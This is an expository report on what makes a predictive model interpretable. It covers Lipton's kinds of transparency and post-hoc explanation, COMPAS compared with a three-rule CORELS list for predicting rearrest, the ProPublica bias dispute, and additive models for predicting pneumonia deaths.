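# What Counts as an Interpretable Predictive Model, and Whether the Answer Depends on Where the Model Is Used

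## What people mean when they call a model interpretable

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a predictive model. It matters most where predictions inform decisions about people. Judges see estimates of a defendant's risk of rearrest, banks see estimates of a borrower's risk of default, and doctors see estimates of a patient's risk of dying. A defendant, a customer or a regulator may want to know how the model produced an estimate and whether to rely on it.

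Researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable. Some say a person must be able to follow the model from start to finish. Others require each of its parts to mean something. Others accept a faithful explanation of individual predictions, even if the model as a whole can't be understood. Still others call a model interpretable if it serves the person who has to use it. The same model can meet some of these standards and fail the rest.

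### Models and their inputs

A predictive model is a function that turns facts about a case into a prediction. The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the function. Training, or fitting, sets these numbers using past data. A simple model of loan default might multiply an applicant's debt by one number, multiply income by another and add the results. Training then picks the two numbers that best fit the record of past loans. Newton's law of gravitation fits the same description, and Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine-learning models differ from such classical models only in size. A neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, may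 have millions of parameters.

How much a person can hope to understand about a model depends first on its input. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two extremes. Tabular data have one row for each case, and each column has its own meaning, such as age, debt or number of past strokes. Raw data, such as photographs or sound files, have no such columns. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers, one of which might give the amount of red at a point near the left edge. If the camera moves slightly, the same number describes a different part of the scene. A loan officer can dispute the claim that debt above 40% of income raises the risk of default, but a birdwatcher has no way to check the claim that a high value for the 51,307th number raises the chance that the photograph shows a sparrow.

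People usually count sparsity, the use of few variables, rules or terms, as part of interpretability when the data are in tables. Sparsity makes little sense for photographs, and Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

In most of this literature, the opposite of an interpretable model is a black box, a term that covers two different situations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Publishing a network with a million parameters doesn't make it simpler, but outsiders at least know which variables go in and can take it apart. If a company keeps its formula secret, the people it scores don't benefit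 from the formula being short, and they may not even be able to submit a test case.

### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers normally test a model by having it predict past cases they had set aside, then comparing the predictions with what happened. This works for any model, however opaque, because it requires only the predictions and the true outcomes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) infers that people who still ask for an interpretation after seeing the test score must care about something the score leaves out. It argues that the demand for interpretability arises when test performance fails to capture the real consequences of using the model.

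Such gaps can have several causes. An employer who screens job applicants wants productive staff, but also wants the screening to be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to express ethics as a number for an algorithm to maximise. Conditions can also change once a model is in use. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, which depend partly on the ratio of a person's debt to their credit limit. Borrowers can improve the ratio by asking for a higher limit and spending as before. This doesn't change their ability to repay, so the score becomes less reliable as more borrowers do it. A test on old data would not reveal this problem, but an analyst who can see that the ratio counts, and for how much, might well foresee it.

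Lipton also observed that people's motives for wanting interpretability do not all require the same thing. They most often cite "trust", but if that means only confidence that the model will be accurate, a good enough test score is sufficient and interpretability adds nothing. A scientist looking for hypotheses about the causes of lung cancer needs to see which variables matter across all patients, while a doctor checking one diagnosis may need only a few similar past cases.

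Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the demand for interpretability to a similar source, which they call incompleteness in the formulation of the problem. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason with, as when they estimate the position of a missile. A lender who wants to avoid discrimination, by contrast, cannot list in advance every form it might take. The lender cannot measure a failure that nobody has described, but an explanation of the model might help the lender notice it.

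By this reasoning, some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use and study have shown that the system works. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of advertising servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Aircraft collisions are extremely serious, so on their view high stakes alone do not make an explanation necessary. Rudin and colleagues agree about advertising but are less willing to accept reliability as a substitute for explanation. They argue that even a very reliable self-driving car would cause problems if its vision system failed, the car crashed and nobody could find the reason.

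### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton then turned from the demand for interpretability to the properties that are supposed to meet it. He called one family of these properties transparency, meaning some understanding of how the model works, and divided it by whether a person understands the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, though Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep the room for disagreement fairly small. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, complicate this definition. Sorting a case with a balanced tree that has 1,024 end points takes only ten questions, so anyone can trace a single prediction in under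 a minute, even though hardly anyone could keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work that a single prediction takes.

So no family of models is inherently interpretable. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list, a deep tree or a linear model with a great many variables can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although people often assume that the first three are easy to understand and neural networks are not. A network with three inputs and two internal units has eleven parameters, and a person with a calculator could work through it in a few minutes. The same person would have to check that 1,999 other rules do not apply before using the last rule in a list of 2,000.

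A model is decomposable if a person can state what each input, parameter and calculation means. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The eleven-parameter network is probably not decomposable, because its two internal units may not correspond to anything with a name, so a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. Models that use anonymised or heavily processed variables are not decomposable either, however short they are.

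Even clear labels on a model's parts can mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Frail people are more likely to get the vaccine and also more likely to fall ill, so a model without those variables can make vaccination look harmful. A reader could understand that model's arithmetic and still wrongly conclude that the vaccine raises the risk of flu.

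Algorithmic transparency, finally, concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that the fitting procedure converges on a unique solution, whatever the data. Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Such a guarantee matters to an engineer whose system must retrain itself on new data without human supervision, but it would mean very little to someone who has just been refused a loan.

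Whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, as is often claimed, therefore depends on the definition. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they lose simulatability when they have thousands of variables and decomposability when those variables are elaborately engineered, as is often necessary to match a network's accuracy. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first.

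### Explanations after the fact, and a loan

Lipton contrasted transparency with post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's predictions that a separate procedure produces after training. The explanation may be a sentence of text, a picture that highlights part of an image, or a list of similar cases ("this tumour resembles these other tumours"), and it need not reveal how the model works. He noted that if human beings count as interpretable, it can only be in this sense, since people give reasons for their decisions and nobody inspects the workings of their brains. Such reasons can mislead, however. He cited findings that American colleges have attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality when the stated reasons disguised discrimination by race or gender.

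To see how the two notions differ, suppose a bank adds up four terms and refuses a loan to anyone whose total is 2 or more.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Debt above 40% of income | +1 |
| Credit history shorter than three years | +1 |
| Five years or more in the same job | −1 |

An applicant has missed no payments, owes 45% of her income, has a two-year credit history and has just changed jobs. She scores 2, so the bank refuses her a loan. She can check the sum, object if the bank has her history wrong, and see that with debt below 40% of her income she would score 1 and get the loan. The score is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that its form is constrained so that its own computation can serve as the explanation. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) write in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* that the model and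 its explanation are the same.

Now suppose that the bank instead averages the answers of 500 decision trees that draw on sixty variables, which is too much for anyone to follow. The bank's analysts run 10,000 old applications through this large model and fit a second, much smaller model to its answers, without using data on whether the borrowers repaid. The small model is a single rule that refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past year or whose debt exceeds 40% of income. Say that the two models agree on 9,000 of the applications. The bank now gives its customers the small model's rule as the reason for its decisions.

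Rudin objects that an explanation which is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model it explains. The bank in this example can partly answer the objection, because it has both outputs for every applicant and can withhold the rule wherever they disagree. But this check can't detect a problem that Rudin considers more important, which is that two models can reach the same outcome in different ways. For example, the large model might ignore debt relative to income and rely on the number of open credit cards, which tends to rise with it. A customer who trusts the rule and pays down her loan but keeps her cards would then not change the model's output. Such an explanation lacks what is usually called faithfulness, a match with what the model actually computes and not only with its outputs.

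There are still practical reasons to use post-hoc methods. Kim and Doshi-Velez note that many of them require only the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, so an outside agency can investigate a model whose owner will not disclose how it works. A company with years of accumulated code may also be unable to start again with a simpler design. Rudin argues that these reasons are not good enough for high-stakes decisions, and that developers should build inherently interpretable models for them from the start.

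### A definition with a blank in it

Inherently interpretable models are harder to define than the four-term score suggests. Rudin's working definition is that such a model is usually constrained in form so that it is either "useful to someone" or consistent with what experts know about the structure of the domain. One such constraint is monotonicity, as when a bank requires that more debt never lower the predicted risk of default, other things being equal. Other constraints require the model to obey the laws of physics or to be a sum of separate effects. Sparsity is often useful for tabular data, and Rudin cites psychological research on how few items people can handle at once, about seven by the classic estimate.

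Rudin and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form. Training looks for the model f, within some class of models, that minimises

average loss of f on the data + C × interpretability penalty of f,

sometimes with hard constraints on top. The loss measures errors. The penalty might count the terms in the model, and C sets the rate of exchange between the two. If the loss is the share of cases that the model gets wrong and C is 0.01, an extra term earns its place only by cutting the error on the training data by at least one percentage point.

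The formula does not define the penalty, so each domain has to define its own. Rudin holds that this is unavoidable because interpretability is specific to the domain, which rules out an all-purpose definition. She compares interpretability with performance. Statisticians have dozens of measures of accuracy, choose among them to suit the problem, and see no need for a single correct one.

This flexibility makes the definition easy to satisfy, since a model need only be "useful to someone" or obey some piece of domain knowledge. A network with a million parameters whose only constraint is that risk must rise with debt technically qualifies, though nobody could follow it. Rudin acknowledges a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones like this. The later version by Rudin and colleagues is stricter in one respect, because it requires the constraints to allow people to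 understand the model, its predictions or the data more easily. Whether people do understand more easily is an empirical question.

### Asking people

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it "in understandable terms to a human". The definition covers both inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, and it emphasizes the person who has to understand them. They criticized researchers for declaring a class of models interpretable based on little more than intuition, then competing to build the most accurate model in that class. They proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

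Application-grounded evaluation uses real experts and real tasks. To evaluate a diagnostic aid, for example, the experimenter has doctors use it and measures whether their diagnoses improve, such as by catching more errors. A good baseline is how much a human colleague's explanation would help. This type of evaluation provides the most direct evidence, but it is also the most expensive.

In human-grounded evaluation, lay volunteers do simplified tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations or saying what would have to change in an input to alter the model's output. In another task, forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the four-term score, volunteers would get the table of points and an application form and predict whether the bank will refuse the application. This task is close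 to an experimental test of Lipton's simulatability.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of terms or the depth of a decision tree, and shows that a new method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

Few researchers have evaluated interpretability with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in a large database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported one. The search would miss any user study that the abstract didn't mention, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a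 tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. Some of the papers without an evaluation claimed that their method didn't need one because it was explainable by design.

Experiments with people can also miss an unfaithful explanation. Suppose volunteers receive the one-line rule for the bank's large model and have to predict its decisions. They will be right about nine times in ten, even though the rule uses debt and the model uses credit cards. Forward simulation can therefore show that people have learned to anticipate a model without showing that they know how it works, so understanding and faithfulness need separate tests.

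### Two words with no settled meaning

Inconsistent vocabulary makes all this harder to follow. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly and uses "explainable" for black boxes with a second model attached. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses this. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. Broniatowski (2021), in a report for NIST titled *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that it is time to see a mechanic. Gambhir and colleagues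 make a third distinction, using interpretability for a model's structure and explainability for its connection to existing scientific knowledge.

Others no longer try to distinguish interpretability from explainability. In *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), the standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge that the field uses terms inconsistently, and they adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term. Seven of the fifteen people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) considered the two words interchangeable. In October 2026, Zhong (2026) still found no consensus in *GFGE*. Some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some hold that explainable models are always interpretable but not the reverse, and some use the words as synonyms.

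In this report, "inherently interpretable" describes a model whose own computation can serve as its explanation, and "post-hoc explanation" means an account that a separate procedure produces afterwards, even where the original papers use other terms. The meaning of "interpretable" on its own remains in dispute. The cases below range from rearrest scores to X-rays, and each has its own deployment context, meaning its data, users, purpose and stakes. For each case, the questions are which definition of an interpretable model fits and whether that definition would still fit if the same model moved to a different setting.

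## Predicting rearrest: COMPAS and a three-rule list

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. It dates from 1998 and had been used to assess more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Defendants answer 137 questions after arrest. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software returns scores from 1 to 10 for general and for violent reoffending. Scores up to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The company that sells COMPAS, formerly Northpointe and now equivant, keeps the exact formula secret.

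*Algorithmic fairness*, a recent article on regulation, describes judges and parole boards as relying increasingly on risk scores over the past decade. *Bias in AI systems* lists parole, bail and sentencing among the uses of COMPAS, and finds no justification for preferring it to simpler models that predict equally well.

### The short list and its accuracy

Much of the public evidence about COMPAS comes from one Florida county. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes, reporters at the news organisation obtained two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County and matched them, by name and date of birth, to later criminal records. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used 6,907 of these records to look for a much simpler model. Rudin was one of the group. Their algorithm, CORELS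 (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS), produced the following list for predicting whether someone will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

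The last line is a default and does not count as a rule. (Some printed versions give the second age band as 21 to 23.)

Angelino and colleagues tested the method by dividing the records into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of rearrest. Results typically varied by almost two percentage points between tests, so the half-point difference means little. Eight other learning algorithms, including random forests, showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy. All of these methods were only modestly better than always predicting "no rearrest", which would have been right 54% of the time because about 46% of the people faced a new charge.

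Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College, who had no part in developing CORELS, reached a similar result with the Broward data. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that their linear model, using seven facts about each defendant, was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS. With only age and the number of previous convictions, their model reached 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Dressel and Farid also paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of defendants and predict what would happen. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) puts the participants' accuracy at 62%. When Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy was 64% for participants, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own statistical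 model.

COMPAS's developer, equivant, argued in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their two-variable model on the same sample, which would inflate its accuracy. It also argued that even if the two models were equally accurate, this confirmed that COMPAS predicts well. The first objection applies less to CORELS, because Angelino and colleagues tested each list on records they had not used to build it. But those records also came from Broward County, so the test can't show how accurate the list would be elsewhere.

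Two models can be equally accurate on yes-or-no predictions and still differ in other ways. Only 11% of the defendants Lin and colleagues studied were rearrested for a violent crime, so a model that predicts no violence from anyone would be right 89% of the time. COMPAS and their own model were no more accurate than that. Lin and colleagues also studied two sets of offenders assessed with a different instrument. Adding ten facts about each person, such as employment and drug use, hardly changed their model's yes-or-no accuracy but improved its ranking of people from lowest to highest risk. An agency with limited places for close supervision needs that ranking, and a list that only divides people into two groups can't provide it.

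### How CORELS finds the list

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules.

This is the general formula for interpretable models, with complexity measured by the number of rules and λ (lambda) as the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01 and there are 7,000 people in the training data, each additional rule must reduce the total number of errors by at least 70. A three-rule list with 2,310 errors would score 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A six-rule list with 2,170 errors would score 0.31 + 0.06 = 0.37, so CORELS would choose the shorter list despite its 140 extra errors. For the Broward lists, Angelino and colleagues set λ at 0.005 and trained on about 6,200 people at a time, so each rule had to reduce the total by at least 32.

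There are several reasons to accept this trade-off for a short list. Rudin mentions that people can keep only a limited number of items in mind, and that a sparse model lets them see how variables work together. The second rule, for instance, shows that two or three prior offences count against a 21-year-old but not against a 40-year-old. A judge could also memorise the list and apply it without a calculator, whereas Dressel and Farid's two-variable model requires multiplication. A short list is also less able to fit chance patterns in the data. When Angelino and colleagues lowered λ and let the lists grow, the rules varied more from one training set to another. They measured the lists' accuracy and size but did not test how well judges understood them.

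Finding the best list is hard because there are many candidates. The Broward data yielded about 122 possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Three of them can form about 1.8 million ordered lists, and five can form about 25 billion. Common methods for building decision trees avoid searching every combination by choosing one condition at a time, but an early choice that looks good may rule out the best complete model. If the resulting model predicts poorly, nobody can tell whether the method missed a better one or simple models can't do better.

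CORELS instead uses branch and bound, which builds lists from the top down and keeps track of the best complete list found so far. Each person gets a prediction from the first rule that applies to them, so later rules can't undo mistakes made by earlier ones. The share of people already misclassified, plus the penalty for the rules used so far, is therefore the minimum score for every list that begins the same way. Suppose that λ is 0.01, the best list so far scores 0.36, and CORELS is considering a pair of opening rules that already misclassify 2,400 of 7,000 people. Any list that begins with this pair must score at least 0.343 + 0.02 = 0.363, which is worse than the best score so far. CORELS can therefore discard all such lists, including 120 three-rule lists and 14,280 four-rule lists, without examining them.

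Further proofs narrow the search. No rule in the best list can apply to less than a share λ of the people, because removing the penalty for such a rule would lower the list's score by more than any new errors could raise it. The proof that saved the most work on the Broward data concerns people whose recorded facts are identical. If 100 men have the same age band and number of prior offences, and 60 of them were rearrested, every list must give all 100 the same prediction and will get at least 40 of them wrong. CORELS can add these unavoidable errors to the minimum score. They also help explain why accuracy levels off, since no model can distinguish between people whose available facts are the same.

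Once CORELS has examined or ruled out every candidate, the best list found is provably optimal. Rudin reports that the search took less than a minute for the Broward data. The proof covers only the training data, the chosen conditions and the chosen λ. It doesn't guarantee that the list will be the most accurate for future defendants, or that no other kind of simple model would do better.

### What secrecy costs

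COMPAS is Rudin's main example of why developers should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She holds that inherently interpretable models are seldom less accurate than black boxes, and has proposed legal mandates to encourage them. But COMPAS may be a black box only because it is secret. The company's documentation describes the violence score as a weighted sum of five terms: age and age at first arrest, which lower the score as they rise, and subscales for history of violence, history of noncompliance, and education and work. Rudin accepts that a published COMPAS would probably count as an interpretable model. She adds that secrecy can encourage complexity, because outsiders could easily work out a secret formula with very few variables.

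Critics who emphasize the 137 questions overstate the complexity of the risk formula. equivant says that most of the questions assess a person's needs, such as for treatment, and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, criminologists with no ties to the company, agree in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that few of the changeable factors on the questionnaire contribute to the overall risk score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) give an intermediate count in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. By their reading of the documentation, each of the two scores draws on the two ages and on three subscales, which together use 26 questionnaire items.

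Even a fairly simple formula is hard to check from outside. Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct how COMPAS uses age. They reasoned that at any given age, the lowest scores should belong to people with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors, so that age alone accounts for the differences among them. If the score was linear in age, as the documentation said, these lowest scores should fall along a straight line. Instead, the lowest raw score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Jackson and Mendoza objected in 2020 that the published equation was only an informal description. In its reply, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin's group asks whether the true formula first transforms age in some proprietary way. Outsiders cannot tell, but publishing one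 line of the formula would settle the question.

Secrecy also makes it hard for a judge to combine the score with other facts. COMPAS scores ignore the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. One Broward defendant charged with kidnapping received the lowest possible score because he had no earlier crimes. A judge using the three-rule list would see that the charge was missing. Publishing the inputs to COMPAS would be enough to correct that misunderstanding, but a judge would also need the formula to decide how much weight to give a fact that the score partly reflects, such as unemployment. The rule list only partly solves this problem, because it gives no probability for the judge to adjust.

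Rudin's next concern is data entry errors. If each of 130 items has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. (Rudin gives 75% in a lecture, using 137 items.) But if only 28 items affect a given score, the chance of an error that could matter falls to about 25%. For the three facts in the rule list, it is about 3%. The short list still has the lower risk of error, but the difference is much smaller than when all 130 items are counted. Many errors would also be too small to move a score from one risk band to another.

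Such mistakes can affect simple models too. Rudin, Wang and Coker describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The defendant was freed before trial and killed a bystander. When a formula is published, people can trace and correct an error. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, learned after being denied parole that his COMPAS form contained a mistake. He could not get the decision changed because, without the formula, he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. Rudin, Wang and Coker also found people in Broward County with long criminal records and very low scores, and could not determine whether the cause was bad data or the formula itself.

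### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that the company could not make up for keeping its formula secret by supplying an explanation with each score, and her reason applies to complicated black boxes as well. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equal to it, so the court could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation must be wrong for some cases, and she objects that if an explanation is right only 90% of the time, people can trust neither it nor the model it explains.

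This argument works best against the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind, a second model that imitates the predictions of the first. Even there, the second model can match the first's outputs without matching its computation, as in the loan example, though some differences in computation are harmless. For example, the three rules above are equivalent to one compound test that predicts rearrest if the person is a man of 18 to 20, is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The test checks the conditions together instead of in order, which doesn't matter to a defendant, who could dispute the same facts under either version. It would matter a great deal if the test instead used postcodes that happened to match those facts for everyone in the data.

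An incomplete description can also be accurate. "The score ignores the current charge" is true of every COMPAS score, although nobody could calculate a score from it. If Rudin, Wang and Coker's assumptions hold, the age curve they produced as outsiders, after the fact, correctly describes one term of the formula and leaves the others unknown. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" therefore doesn't cover statements that describe part of a model without trying to replace it. She suggests calling approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which allows that they can convey something true.

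A true but partial explanation can still mislead by what it omits. Rudin finds the same fault in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected a prediction. Suppose a defendant is correctly told that his youth raised his score, but his answers about work raised it more. He has then missed the part he could most usefully contest. Only someone who knew the whole formula could be sure that nothing important was missing, and the defendant doesn't know it.

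The last step of Rudin's argument, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the model, is weaker. COMPAS was right about 66% of the time in Broward County, and a poor explanation of its scores is not evidence against that figure. A court could reasonably trust the score as a rough forecast for a large group of defendants but still be unable to tell whether it was correct for an individual such as Rodríguez, who needed that assurance.

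### The dispute over ProPublica's model

Rudin's main example of an unfaithful explanation is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores of 6,172 defendants to see what predicted a medium or high score. The model included race, sex, age, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score.

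In Rudin's view, ProPublica built a linear model that imitated COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and wrongly concluded that COMPAS did too. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the Broward data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS calculated without it. Rudin, Wang and Coker tested this by subtracting their age curve from the scores and training several kinds of model to predict the remainder. Adding race to the inputs made little difference. For one of the most accurate methods, the typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

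Rudin, Wang and Coker fault ProPublica for assuming that scores change in a straight line with age, but ProPublica's published model does not assume this. It puts age into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the model treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same, though the reconstructed curve puts them about 0.7 points apart on the raw scale. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger than white defendants, so race could still stand in for age differences within a band.

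The two sides were also partly making different claims. ProPublica described race as "quite predictive of a higher score", a claim about COMPAS's outputs that could be true even if the formula ignores race. Twelve items about education and work feed into both scores, and ProPublica did not have defendants' answers to them. If black defendants more often reported trouble finding work, they would receive higher scores than white defendants of the same age with the same record. ProPublica's model would then be accurate about who gets higher scores, but reading it as an account of the formula would give the wrong reason for the difference.

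ProPublica also had evidence that didn't depend on a model of COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, attributes ProPublica's conclusion of bias to faulty statistics. Holsinger and colleagues explain part of the reasoning, which is that if a score is equally reliable for two groups with different rates of rearrest, its error rates for those groups will necessarily differ.

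Anyone can verify that the CORELS list doesn't refer to race, yet Angelino and colleagues found that its error rates differ between black and white defendants much as those of COMPAS do. They suggest that this is because black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Publishing the COMPAS formula would thus have ended the argument about whether it uses race, but people could still disagree about whether its unequal error rates were acceptable.

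### What a readable rule leaves in dispute

The three-rule list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no criminal record will be rearrested, but that a woman of the same age with no record will not. If the man still has no record when he turns 21, the list predicts that he won't be rearrested either. A defendant can check these predictions in seconds, correct a wrong age or number of offences, and tell the court exactly what he objects to.

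Some people will probably object to using sex to predict rearrest. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS again with only age and prior offences, and it produced the same new list in all ten tests: predict rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was again about as accurate as COMPAS. A court could therefore leave out sex with little loss of overall accuracy, and the list would no longer predict rearrest for the 19-year-old man with no record. It is harder to decide whether to use age, because age predicts rearrest so well. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model based on age alone was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

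A defendant might also ask why the court uses this list and not a slightly different one. In seven of the ten tests, CORELS produced the three-rule list or an equivalent. In the other three, it added a rule that predicts rearrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Each list was optimal for its training data, so the prediction for a 24-year-old with two prior offences depends on which tenth of the records the researchers happened to leave out. That defendant could understand both lists without having been given a good reason to prefer one.

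Other disagreements concern the data. The lists predict new charges, which are only a partial record of crime. Dressel and Farid pointed out that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences, so both the number of prior offences and the outcome may reflect how police work as well as how people behave. ProPublica checked a sample of 400 cases and found that it had matched 3.75% to the wrong records. A reader can't detect either problem from the rules. Angelino and colleagues caution that their models are unsuitable for making policy, because they don't identify causes or account for how serious different mistakes are. The list's predictions are wrong about a third of the time, so even a judge who understands it completely must still decide what to do with them.

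The list would be just as easy to follow in a probation office, but less useful. Holsinger and colleagues argue that risk assessment should also identify things that can change, such as drug use, unemployment and antisocial friends, because probation officers can reduce reoffending by addressing them. No treatment programme can alter a person's age or past offences. For an officer planning two years of supervision, the long COMPAS questionnaire, including the many questions that don't affect the risk score, may be more informative than the three rules.

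## Predicting death from pneumonia: additive models and the asthma error

The three-rule list for rearrest gives only a yes or a no, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone with pneumonia needs to know the probability that the patient will die. In the mid-1990s, a project involving several American institutions tested whether machine learning could estimate that probability, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

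*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict death from pneumonia in which neural networks were the most accurate models. The researchers decided not to use them on patients because another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

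The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma variable, but they worried more about dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for instance, a network might rate them as safe to send home. The project therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the asthma weight and change it.

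### A sum of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died, and recorded 46 facts about each, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and X-ray findings. They wanted a model as accurate as a black box but as easy to correct as logistic regression, and they chose an additive model with pairwise terms. If p is the predicted probability of death, the model has the form

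log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of death, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The left side is the logarithm of these odds, or log-odds. On the right, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables and can be shown as a heat map. The curves can bend or jump, whereas logistic regression would require them to be straight lines. Training fits the single-variable curves first, then adds pairs that help explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia model includes 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms counting the single-variable curves.

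A doctor finds the patient's value on a curve's horizontal axis and reads off the score. In the pneumonia model, age contributes about −0.27 for patients under 50, nothing at 70 and +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which multiplies the odds of death by at least 2.7. The doctor adds all the scores to the baseline and converts the total to a probability.

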